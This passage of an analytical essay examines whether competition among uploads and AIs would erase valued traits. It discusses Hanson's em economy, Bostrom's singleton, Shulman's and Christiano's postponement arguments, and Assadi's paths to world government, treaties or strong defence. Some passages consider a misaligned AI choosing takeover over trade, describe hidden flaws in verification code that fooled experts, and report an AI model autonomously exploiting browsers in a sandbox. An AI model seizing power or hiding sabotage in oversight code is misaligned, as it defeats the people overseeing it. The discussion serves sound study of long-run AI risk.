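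If voters insist on doing something, Hanson would have politicians tax uploads and compensate the losers. A tax of $20,000 a year on each copy would raise the Bobs' minimum to $60,000, so there would be 250,000 of them instead of 375,000. The tax would raise $5 billion a year, enough to pay each of the 100,000 displaced human lawyers $50,000. Hanson notes that such a tax, counted per copy, takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich. In this example, each Bob would still be living on $4,000. He also warns against especially heavy taxes on uploads. A flat tax wouldn't change which uploads are selected, because Bob and Alice would pay the same amount and Bob would still outbid Alice. Changing that would require taxing them at different rates, which Hanson did not propose.

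### The Age of Em as a forecast

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) expands the essay into a book-length description of a world run by uploads, now called *ems*, short for emulations. Hanson expects this world within a century or so. A few dense, hot cities hold billions of ems, and the economy doubles every month or faster. Most ems descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work, and they tend to work about twelve hours of each subjective day. Humans are retired and live comfortably on their investments. The era may last only a calendar year or two, but the typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed and would experience it as a millennium or two.

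Once a thousand scanned humans are competing for jobs and a thousand useful tweaks to their minds are available, Hanson's book expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. With the original hardware prices in the lawyer example, running costs are about $36,000, and four times that is $144,000, not far below what the human lawyers first earned. Reviewing the book in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, and thought that Hanson hinted at 50 percent. For a lawyer with those costs, 50 percent would leave $18,000 a year after running costs, and 1 percent would leave about $360.

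In a 2016 Econlib post, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He thinks that if they did, most of Hanson's detail about em society would be wrong. Some support for Caplan comes from the 1994 essay, in which lenders look for extreme and pliable people. Hanson's ems are workaholics too, but they also tend to be married and religious, because he thinks such people get more done.

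Hanson's forecast of low wages in the em world isn't evidence that regulation would fail, because one of his simplifying assumptions is that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. In the book's *Introduction*, he says that he mainly wants to foresee what will happen, not to say what should. He calls many of his conclusions weak guesses and describes the scenario as a baseline from which to work out variations. He does write that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He makes a similar exception for the distant future, when he expects near-subsistence living "without strong regulation from a universe-spanning government".

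Hanson also assumes that nobody can usefully rearrange an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks, which excludes Bostrom's mindless outsourcers from his scenario. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that it was particularly hard to see beyond that point. Bostrom's outsourcers may therefore come after Hanson's ems, so an em world full of recognisable people would be no reason to think the danger had passed.

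### Design against selection

Hanson also has a broader, historical reason for expecting competition to win. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he writes that people and organisations have always made plans, and some of their plans visibly changed the details of history. But the best explanations of its overall trends involve competition and selection among species, cultures, empires, firms and political factions. People tend to forget this when they imagine a future they would like. H. G. Wells, for example, had selection produce the dystopia of *The Time Machine* but planners produce the utopia of *Things to Come*.

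Hanson traces the preference for planning to our forager ancestors, who made important decisions by consensus and disapproved of open competition. He is sceptical of the long-term vision he hears most often, in which a single AI without internal conflicts becomes all-powerful and immortal. He argues that coordinating to overturn the results of competition is hard in practice, and that the complex structures people build to do it tend to rot.

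This is suggestive evidence at best about a singleton. Hanson offers a generalisation about history without testing it, and history contains no case of a power without outside rivals. His account also has large exceptions. In the same post, he attributes recent trends in slavery, democracy, fertility, leisure and war to rising wealth, which has let people drift back towards forager attitudes. If that is right, neither design nor selection explains some of the biggest changes of the past few centuries. Selection may catch up later, as Hanson expects, but the record would still show that other forces can outweigh it for centuries without anyone organising to stop it.

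Hanson comes closest to Bostrom's question in *On Evolved Values* (December 2021). He predicts that, given enough further evolution, our descendants will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl, which he says would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He and Bostrom therefore agree on the need for a single power.

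They disagree about what such a power would achieve. Hanson argues that selection would continue under it. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce and how, evolution will favour those who are good at gaining influence over the government, and under an autocrat it will favour those who are good at pleasing the autocrat. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on blocking a few variants. It is a smaller problem for steering, because a government that rewards eudaemonic lives wants people to adapt to its rewards. Steering would run into trouble if influencing the government were easier than living in the way it meant to reward. Hanson later added that there might be an equilibrium in which maximising reproduction also served other values, though he thought it might be hard to maintain for long and could drift.

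Hanson thinks stopping evolution would be a mistake even if it were possible. It would work only until our civilisation met an expanding alien one, and he fears that until then society would slowly decay while clinging to its old values. This is a judgement about which outcome is worse, and someone who expected selection to lead to a universe without consciousness could accept the rest of his argument and still choose the slow decay.

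### A competent government with bad goals

Even so, Hanson writes in *Beware Competent World Govt*, a post from around the end of 2025, that he has long thought a world government "pretty likely eventually", partly because people are so eager to decide their future together. He had worried that it might rot, destroy civilisation or forbid the settlement of space. Those dangers seemed remote to him because existing forms of government aren't capable of running a world, and any world government built from them probably wouldn't last long.

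Hanson changed his mind about which danger to fear because of *futarchy*, which he invented. Under futarchy, people argue about which outcomes they want and express them as measures, and speculative markets estimate which decisions would raise those measures. Traders who guess well make money, so the estimates should be good. In *Futarchy Futurism* (about December 2024), Hanson imagined a world government that used futarchy to pursue some widely shared long-term goal. He thought that if a collapsing civilisation could not achieve the goal, pursuing it might be enough to prevent a collapse.

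A year later, Hanson admitted that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad goals. Such a government might aim to last as long as possible and keep its residents happy in the meantime. Hanson thinks it might be quite effective at preventing rivals from arising while its population shrank comfortably towards extinction. This is in tension with his earlier confidence that structures built to suppress competition decay. A government that chose self-preservation as its goal and pursued it competently might hold off selection for a long time, which is much of what Bostrom's argument requires.

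In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, online by December 2025, Hanson suggests that weak government may be a big reason for so much past competition. Better government would let societies manage with less competition. Some places would use their new competence to become more adaptive and others would decline faster than before, and he expects that variety to be useful in the long run, after a possibly painful transition. But that variety requires several governments, because if the only government chose badly, there would be no better-run neighbour to take over.

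Hanson's newer posts stem from a worry about *cultural drift*, his term for norms that change quickly while selection is too weak to weed out the harmful ones. Low fertility is his main example. In *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, from May 2026, he says it seems bad for a world government to control competition in order to protect shared human values. He argues that those values are themselves drifting, so they aren't precious enough to freeze. He would let capitalism run most things because he considers it the strongest force for adaptation now at work. Bostrom could answer that consciousness and the enjoyment of life aren't passing fashions, and Hanson's examples of drift don't concern them.

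Hanson applies the same view to AI in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, online by July 2026. He argues that people resist letting markets govern more of human life but seem more relaxed about letting markets govern AIs, and that competition among AIs could be strong enough to end the drift. He sees two obstacles: people might love AIs so much that they shield them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture. Many people who work on AI safety would regard such laws as the minimum, but Hanson thinks they would block the selection he hopes for.

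Yet he no longer wants to leave everything to blind selection. In *The End of Culture*, from July 2026, he says that his most promising remedies all replace accidental cultural variation and selection with deliberate steering. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments, and come to value adaptation, which he considers the hardest of these. One of his suggestions is a market that estimates how well a small group will do in the long run. The group's leaders would be rewarded when the estimate rises and fired when it falls. In his summary of *Directed Culture Trials*, a post from 15 October 2026, he warns that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

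Bostrom proposed steering in 2004 to protect traits that competition might eliminate, while Hanson now proposes it to keep societies from losing the traits that competition would reward. Both proposals would need institutions that can stick to a course even when many of the people living under them oppose it. Hanson's version has one advantage: it could start small, without worldwide agreement, because a group steering towards adaptation should gain on its rivals.

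## The case that valued traits can survive open competition

Bostrom and Hanson both assume that a mind that devotes any resources to frills will lose ground to one that puts everything into growth. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two researchers who write about AI and the long-run future, argue that this need not happen, because a mind can put off the frills. If it competes as hard as its rivals until the competition ends, and only then turns to what it values, its values put it at almost no disadvantage. Shulman worked this out for the settlement of space, in reply to a model that Hanson published in 1998.

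### A race that uses up everything

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks what a region of space would look like after a wave of colonists had passed through it. In his model, space is nearly empty except for scattered oases, such as stars. Colonists spread by sending out seeds, which are craft that can each start a colony. When a seed lands at an oasis, its colony grows, builds more seeds and launches them at oases farther out. Nobody can enforce property rights in an oasis that nobody has reached, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson also assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that the process runs long enough for selection to determine who is in front.

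The colonists have to make several trade-offs. A colony that waits longer can build more seeds, but they leave later. Faster seeds gain time but cost more, so there are fewer of them. Hardening a seed against dust and cosmic rays also costs more, but more of the seeds arrive. Hanson combines these in a formula for the number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region:

G = R ÷ (C × A),

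where R is what the colony has to spend at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight.

At the front of the wave, G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, falls to one. Suppose a colony doubles its resources every ten years and after a century can launch 1,000 seeds. If one in a hundred survives, it will found ten new colonies. A neighbour that launches its seeds 33 years earlier can send only about 100 and will found one colony, but that colony will be 33 years ahead. If its descendants do the same at every stop, they will soon be at the front. As long as colonies at the front can do more than replace themselves, some of them can pull ahead by using the surplus to move faster. The front is therefore stable only when each colony just replaces itself and moves as fast as that allows.

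Sturdiness can make a seed far more valuable at the front. If the risk per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk lets one in a million survive. A trillion ordinary seeds are therefore worth as much at the front as a million seeds with half the risk per light year, or a thousand with a quarter of the risk.

Most of the settled universe would eventually be far behind the front, so what happens there matters more than what happens at the front. Hanson expects colonists who fall behind to keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

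Hanson lists what the model omits, including coordination among colonies and slower waves of colonists with other preferences. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half as much volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). It would give people who want more than speed a second chance, though only with resources the first wave left behind because they took too long to exploit. Ten years later, Hanson wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of personalities among colonists will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

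### Postponing enjoyment

The easiest assumption to question is that colonists who fall behind will keep racing. Colonists could plan from the start to race only while it helps. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Shulman (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can travel at nearly top speed to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and only then start creating those happy lives.

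He estimates how much the plan would slow them down. Each probe needs an AI, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to produce welfare later might add one part in a billion to that. But data storage is only a small part of a probe that also carries engines, shielding and manufacturing equipment, so the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorite strikes and uneven gaps between stars would affect the race more than the instructions would.

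If the race never ended, even this handicap would defeat the Eudaimonians, because the faster Locusts would eventually surround them. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends after some billions of light years. If the two civilisations start ten light years apart, the Eudaimonians lead by up to ten light years in directions away from the Locusts. By a rough calculation, they can keep some of that lead over 10 billion light years only if their handicap is less than one part in a billion. Shulman's estimate of the handicap from the instructions is a thousand times smaller than that.

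Two equally fast civilisations would split the reachable galaxies about evenly, and Shulman points out that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe with only Eudaimonians. But there would be some waste. Locusts behind the front might dismantle whole solar systems for a one in ten trillion chance of getting a rocket back to the front. The Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. That gain shrinks as unclaimed territory runs out, and anyone who wants to use the last galaxies has no reason to burn them. Shulman doesn't estimate how much the Eudaimonians would have burned by then. But if galaxies fill space evenly, about half of those within reach lie in the outermost fifth of the distance, where the least territory is left to race for and there is therefore the least reason to burn resources.

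Other parts of the plan may be a greater handicap than the instructions. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if burning a galaxy makes the trip to the next one slightly faster, perhaps by 1 percent. He distinguishes a race between two civilisations that both want to use galaxies, for whatever purpose, from a race against Locusts. The two civilisations would both prefer to race less wastefully, so they could gain from an agreement. Locusts would refuse any such agreement because they want to burn galaxies. With a 1 percent handicap, Eudaimonians who declined to burn would lose their ten-light-year lead within about 1,000 light years. If they burned as much as the Locusts, they would keep up but have less to enjoy at the end.

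Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require preventing Locust-like values from arising or growing powerful, which leads back towards something like Bostrom's singleton. But he admits that he chose the Locusts as an especially awkward opponent, and actual competition might never produce them. Whether it would depends largely on how many generations selection has to work with. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations and could be strong. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a different plan, by Armstrong and Sandberg, in which one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy and each probe's descendants settle the stars there. Selection would then have far fewer generations in which to produce Locust-like values. However, *Space races* warns that this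 plan isn't optimised for speed, so competition might push colonists towards a different one.

### Patience

Shulman's argument about space also applies to competition in general, as Christiano (2013) argues in *Why might the future be good?*. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need to survive, gather resources and defend them. The first agent would be foolish to start by making people happy while the second took everything. Christiano concludes that selection among agents that plan far enough ahead does not favour one goal over another.

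He gives two reasons why history has not looked like this. First, animals, and mostly people too, act on drives with immediate goals, so the ones that multiply are those whose drives happen to make them multiply. Second, people are bad at passing on their values. For example, a charity meant to last for generations has to hire new staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the people available for hire. Machines that could plan over long periods and specify their successors' values would escape both limits.

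Christiano concludes that selection would then favour patience. Suppose two equally rich investors each earn 5 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends two percentage points of the return on concerts. After 500 years the first is about 15,000 times as rich as the second. If the first investor was saving to build concert halls, a love of music has survived, but only in the investor who put off spending on it. The example also supports part of Bostrom's case, since the investor who paid for concerts every year ends up with almost none of their combined wealth.

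Christiano accepts this consequence and expects preferences about what happens to oneself in the near term to lose nearly all their influence. His optimism depends on a separate guess that people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic. He expects a world built on those wishes to be worse by his own standards than one built on his own values, perhaps by a factor of 10 but probably not 1,000. He concedes that his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals.

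In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013), who writes about how to reduce suffering, finds the argument plausible but takes less comfort from it. He agrees that altruism may not fall to zero, because altruists who plan ahead can fight for power as hard as anyone, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and states also plan strategically, and he doesn't see how caring about the world a million years from now would help anyone displace them. Selfish people can be patient too, since someone who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to save as any altruist. And much of today's compassion comes from emotions that selection may remove.

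This is a good reply to Christiano's prediction about who will have the most influence. It is weaker against Shulman's argument, which requires only that patient altruists keep roughly the share they start with. Tomasik also distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because people can easily construct convincing ones for opposite conclusions. He guesses that the long-run balance between selfish and altruistic forces will resemble the balance among today's elites.

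Christiano later restated the idea for a contest between humans and AI. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that works about as well. He offers this as an assumption to use in other arguments, not as an established fact. In the discussion that followed, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. People who care less than AIs about the long run would also start at a disadvantage. Christiano shared a related worry, that people might hand their resources to an AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

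### Keeping the same values until the end

Postponement works only if whoever finally stops competing still wants what the founders wanted. While the race lasts, Eudaimonians and Locusts behave almost identically, so selection has little difference to act on and neither removes nor maintains the Eudaimonians' dormant values. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that goals with no use in the competition might disappear, as whales' feet did.

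Accurate inheritance would prevent this, and digital minds can pass on their traits much more accurately than humans can. If nine in ten human families passed on the resolve to one day stop racing in each generation, about one family line in 38,000 would still have it after 100 generations. If digital minds lost it in only one copy per million, 99.99 percent of their lines would still have it after 100 generations, and error-correcting codes could make losses much rarer.

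But exact copying preserves only the parts of a mind that it doesn't redesign, and competitors may have to redesign themselves. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that goals would stay stable through major self-modification. He also reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that a civilisation facing alien rivals might feel forced to build more powerful successors before it could verify their goals. Locusts could skip some of that checking if they cared only that their successors spread. A handicap of one part in a billion comes to ten years in a 10-billion-year race, so the Eudaimonians' checking must put them no more than about a decade behind in total. A decade might be enough if technology had stopped improving before the probes left, as Hanson's model assumes, but not if the race required hundreds of new designs that each took a year to verify.

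The danger may therefore be greatest early on, when designs are changing fastest. One commenter on Christiano's post asked why planners with stable values should outcompete rivals without them, or even survive alongside them. Christiano thought people would probably handle the transition to machine intelligence, but put the chance below 90 percent. He added that a competitor unable to reason about the future should be weak in the long run, unless it first won an irreversible victory, for example by killing everyone else. The commenter then explained that any planners with stable values that humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive among rivals, even if they could survive as a singleton.

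Shulman mentions another option: the probes could obey later orders that travel behind the front. Then they wouldn't need to carry a full account of their makers' values. But whoever sent the orders would still have to keep the same values for billions of years, and the probes would have to recognise the right sender.

### Holding on to the winnings

The Eudaimonians also have to defend the galaxies they have won. When the race ends, the Locusts run out of new territory too, and those galaxies become the best remaining fuel within reach. If the Eudaimonians then have to match the Locusts' spending on weapons forever, they can never start on the happy lives.

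One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks it about 80 percent likely that combat in space favours the defender, and so expects unrestrained Locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20 percent. Things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets to a star first could protect it with a small part of its resources unless the attackers sent far more. A serious counterargument, which the commenter also raises, is that the most efficient structures for using those resources might be too large to dodge an attack. The discussion also includes a guess of about 40 percent that some agents could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, including any defended star. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours defence, but he doesn't share their confidence. These percentages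 are personal judgements, not results from a worked-out model of such a war.

If their defences were doubtful, the Eudaimonians could quickly use their resources on worthwhile lives before anyone attacked. They would give up the extra computing they could do with the same energy by waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool.

Exact copying helps less here than in keeping values stable, because it gives a digital mind backups but also lets an attacker multiply its soldiers. Earth also lacks the distances that might protect a star. An upload that retires after fifty years of work still has to pay for hardware in a market full of minds that never retired, and those minds may control the courts that would decide whether it kept its savings. Shulman's argument is therefore less reassuring about Bostrom's economy of uploads than about galaxies.

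### How much of history the wait would take up

A race across 10 billion light years lasts at least 10 billion years, but a colony can stop competing as soon as nothing it does could affect the front. Colonies near the starting point may reach that stage early. If a colony's resources could support minds for a trillion years, even competing for the full 10 billion would take up only 1 percent of that time. Few minds would have to live through the race, because probes would consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, and would spend most of the flight on standby.

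In an economy of uploads, the competing workers would be the population. At the speed of Hanson's typical em, a century of competition would feel like 100,000 years. If everyone postponed enjoyment until the end, nearly all the lives in that period would consist of work for the benefit of whoever was there afterwards. Uploads that value enjoyment but are willing to wait for it could win the competition, and most of history would still look like Bostrom's *all work and no fun*.

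Digital minds could postpone enjoyment more easily than humans, who would die before a century-long wait ended. An upload could pay a small fee to be stored and resume when the competition was over. But a stored mind earns nothing, and if it left a copy running to compete, that copy would have to live through the whole wait.

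## World government, treaty or strong defence

Putting off enjoyment is worthwhile only if competition eventually eases, and Assadi describes three conditions under which it could. He asks how people might avoid an *evolutionary future*, his term for one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. Such a future isn't necessarily bad. The term excludes both compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as that between businesses or candidates for office.

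Assadi sees two ways competition could shape the distant future. Technology might stop improving, and whatever practices win at that point could keep winning indefinitely. Competition might also change what the competitors want, so a power that later stopped competition would be protecting values that competition had already altered.

A world government could ban practices that give their users a competitive advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Without one, rival powers might still agree on the same bans. If they couldn't agree, defence might be so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked and let its rivals get ahead. Assadi claims only that each of these would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could still choose to let competition continue, or try to control it and fail.

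### How one power could come to rule

Assadi starts from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A world government would hold that monopoly wherever people or their successors live. Nobody could escape its rules by moving, and no outside rival could take advantage of its restraint.

A world government might form by consent, as national leaders gradually handed over power. Present international bodies are a long way from this because they can't use force against a state that defies them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds help from those it finds working on a bomb. Assadi also mentions Hanson's idea that national elites are merging into a single global one, which might eventually govern without anyone having founded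 a government. The push could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

Conquest is the other route, and it could follow from uneven growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and from the margins of politics to a leading position. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 percent. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same gain would take a country from 15 percent to only about 76 percent. Reaching 95 percent would require a gain of more than 100-fold. The acceleration would also have to stay in one country, and it might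 happen in several at about the same time.

Even a huge economic advantage may not be enough to conquer a rival. Assadi thinks a coalition with 5 percent of world output could defend itself against the other 95 percent if it had nuclear weapons. But a change in the balance between attack and defence could make conquest possible with no change in wealth, for instance if one nuclear power learned to block everyone else's missiles.

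Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves in ever larger units. Bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and there are now regional alliances and global institutions. He adds that disasters can speed this up, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to social animals. He also notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even one that did so for a million years before breaking up would have covered only a tiny part of the time in which the Earth can support life.

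The trend seems to me better evidence that a world government could form than that it would last. Fear of rivals has been one of the main reasons for building larger states, but it would disappear once the last two states merged. A commenter on *Singleton*, a forum post about the benefits and dangers of world government, objects that unification would just turn wars between states into wars of secession and conflicts between interest groups. A world state that couldn't put down such threats wouldn't be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

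### Could one AI project take a decisive lead?

A single company or laboratory might also become a coordinating power if its AI improved so fast that nobody could catch up. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an online argument on this subject, mostly from 2008, between Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three kinds of technological landscape. If the landscape is smooth, nobody can dominate even when competitors keep their discoveries secret. If it is steep, a competitor that keeps its discoveries secret can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If it contains cliffs, then even among competitors that share everything, one will eventually make a further discovery that lets it take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks AI is a technology with cliffs. An AI with the wrong goals would then have little reason not to take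 over. In his example, it could get 10 units of what it wants by trading with people or 1,000 by taking over.

Hanson replies that past innovations give little support for this. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and early hypertext as part of a plan to make tools that would help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not take over anything. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He expects leads to be large when early wins help a project achieve later ones or when success depends on a few crucial choices, and small when competitors can copy one another, follow common standards and buy parts from one another. He thinks information leaks more easily now than in the distant past, and that this is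 a large part of why farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, which left no trace of any rival form.

He also warns that people can bring about a fight for total victory by expecting one. Competitors who believe the winner will take everything stop sharing, and on a steep landscape this allows one of them to win. Yudkowsky agrees about steep landscapes but thinks sharing wouldn't help at a cliff.

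Their main disagreement is about speed. Hanson finds it hardest to believe that an AI could go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, too fast for rival teams to react. He grants that if this were true and nobody could stop others from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a safe AI first.

How much a lead in time is worth depends on the rate of growth. Suppose one developer is always four months ahead of another on the same path. If the amount of research their AIs can do doubles every year, the leader can do about 1.26 times as much as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader can do 16 times as much, and if it doubles every week, about 170,000 times as much.

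In late 2026 the leading developers are closer together than that. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on it. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 to GPT-6 Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the trend but call it just one data point. By 17 November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second, behind Fable 5.2, while Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked it first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

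The gaps are wider outside the top group. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. *How far behind are open models?* puts models that anyone can download 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Hardware is less evenly spread. According to Bogaart and her co-authors, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

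All this fits Hanson's view that information leaks and leads are short. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because competitors could be nearly level until just before a sudden jump in capability. The scores also cover only released models, so a developer's private lead could be larger.

Uploads could also give one group a decisive lead. In the same debate, Carl Shulman pointed out that humans could live off their investments in Hanson's world only if the uploads were obedient and controllable, and that whoever controlled them could use them to create a singleton by force.

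### Agreements between rivals

If no single power takes over, the remaining ones might agree to restrain themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed that groups can often protect a shared resource without a ruler. Assadi retells one of her cases, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their first spots, and then each moved along by one every day. They policed this themselves, which was fairly easy because anyone who found another boat in his spot knew at once who was cheating. States have managed something similar globally, for example with the ozone treaty.

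Agreements on more dangerous matters are harder, even among perfectly rational rivals. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war, Assadi gives two reasons, *private information* and *weak commitment*. Suppose two states both want a territory worth $100 billion, and a war over it would cost each of them $10 billion. If they agree that the stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect $50 billion from a war after costs, and the weaker state $30 billion. Any division that gives the stronger state between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both than fighting.

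Now suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 80 percent, while its opponent still thinks the odds are even. The stronger state won't accept less than $70 billion, and the other won't offer more than $60 billion. Telling the opponent about the weapon might not persuade it, because a bluffing state would say the same thing. Proving that the weapon exists might help the opponent defend against it. Assadi's own example is that if the United States tried to prove it could strike back after a nuclear attack, it might make its forces easier to destroy.

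Weak commitment would remain a problem even if both sides knew everything. A state that receives 60 percent of the territory becomes stronger and can later try to take the rest. Its neighbour can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are better. Copyable minds would make the problem worse. If a treaty limited the number of copies, a member whose workforce could double every ten days might break the limit and have eight times as many workers a month later.

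But digital minds might also be easier to trust. An upload or an AI could let others inspect its motives, which a human leader can't do, and cryptography might allow states to prove one fact about their forces while hiding the rest. Assadi doubts that anyone can yet know whether technology will help honesty or deception more. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing one another their code, but he replies that if these AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their code no better than we understand our brains, although they might redesign themselves to be easier to read. Inspecting one mind also gives no information about copies running elsewhere, so a treaty would still need a way to monitor hardware.

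Members could also put money in escrow, as Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed for climate treaties. Each country would deposit a large sum in advance and lose it if caught breaking the rules. Suppose a country could gain $10 billion by cheating, would keep the gain even if caught, and had a one in four chance of being caught. The deposit would have to be more than $40 billion to deter it. This could work for fishing quotas or emissions, but no deposit would deter a country that expected to rule the world by cheating, because it could then take the money back.

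Rivals could also jointly build machines to enforce their agreement, which Bostrom and Shulman call *treaty bots*. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the design. A 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation, showed how difficult that could be. Contestants tried to hide a flaw in software that two imaginary states would use to check that warheads were real before dismantling them. The winning code looked innocent to expert readers and behaved properly in testing, but would later approve fakes, so that a state could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

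A contest of this kind shows that such cheating is possible, but not how often real inspectors would miss it. Inspectors could insist on simpler code or on a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. According to Assadi, the researcher Lennart Heim suggested that the winning trick might have failed in such a language, but warned that the two sides could still misread what had been proved. A treaty bot able to police a civilisation of digital minds would be far more complicated than the short program the experts read in the contest.

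Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted the same things, and Assadi considers whether their goals might converge. Richer people care less about each extra dollar, so they may have less reason to fight over wealth. Moral disagreements might shrink if they rest on mistakes about facts, if there are moral truths for everyone to discover, or if careful reflection leads different people to similar values. The argument from wealth is the least helpful for digital minds. Assadi points out that it depends on present human psychology, which could change, and workers on Hanson's subsistence wages wouldn't be rich anyway.

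### Ignoring one's rivals

World government and treaties both work by getting everyone to follow the same rules. Strong defence would make that unnecessary. If rivals can't take what a group has, the group doesn't need to imitate them when they grow faster, just as isolated islanders could keep hunting and gathering while farming spread across the continents. Each group could then decide for itself how much consciousness, leisure or art to keep.

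Defence's advantage over attack would have to hold however outmatched the defender was, and it might not exist yet when a group first needs it. Assadi notes that competing hard until the advantage exists, as Shulman suggests, requires people willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future. On Earth, digital minds would share networks with their rivals and would be only as safe as the software they ran on.

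Recent evidence on software defence isn't encouraging. Bogaart and her co-authors describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, without human help. It worked from security fixes that the developers had published but users had not yet received. Faster updates would close that gap, and the experiment took place in a sandbox, so it doesn't show that attack will always be cheaper than defence. But new attack abilities also spread quickly. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best downloadable model matches the level closed models had reached about half a year earlier.

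Strong defence also leaves each group to control evolution among its own members. A well-defended city of uploads could ignore the uploads outside, but the fastest copiers inside would still make up a growing share of the population unless the city controlled them.

### A lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions in a formula. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three fail, then

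P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong treaty, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these chances at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying them gives about 0.25, so this person should think an evolutionary future is at least 25 percent likely. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular figures.

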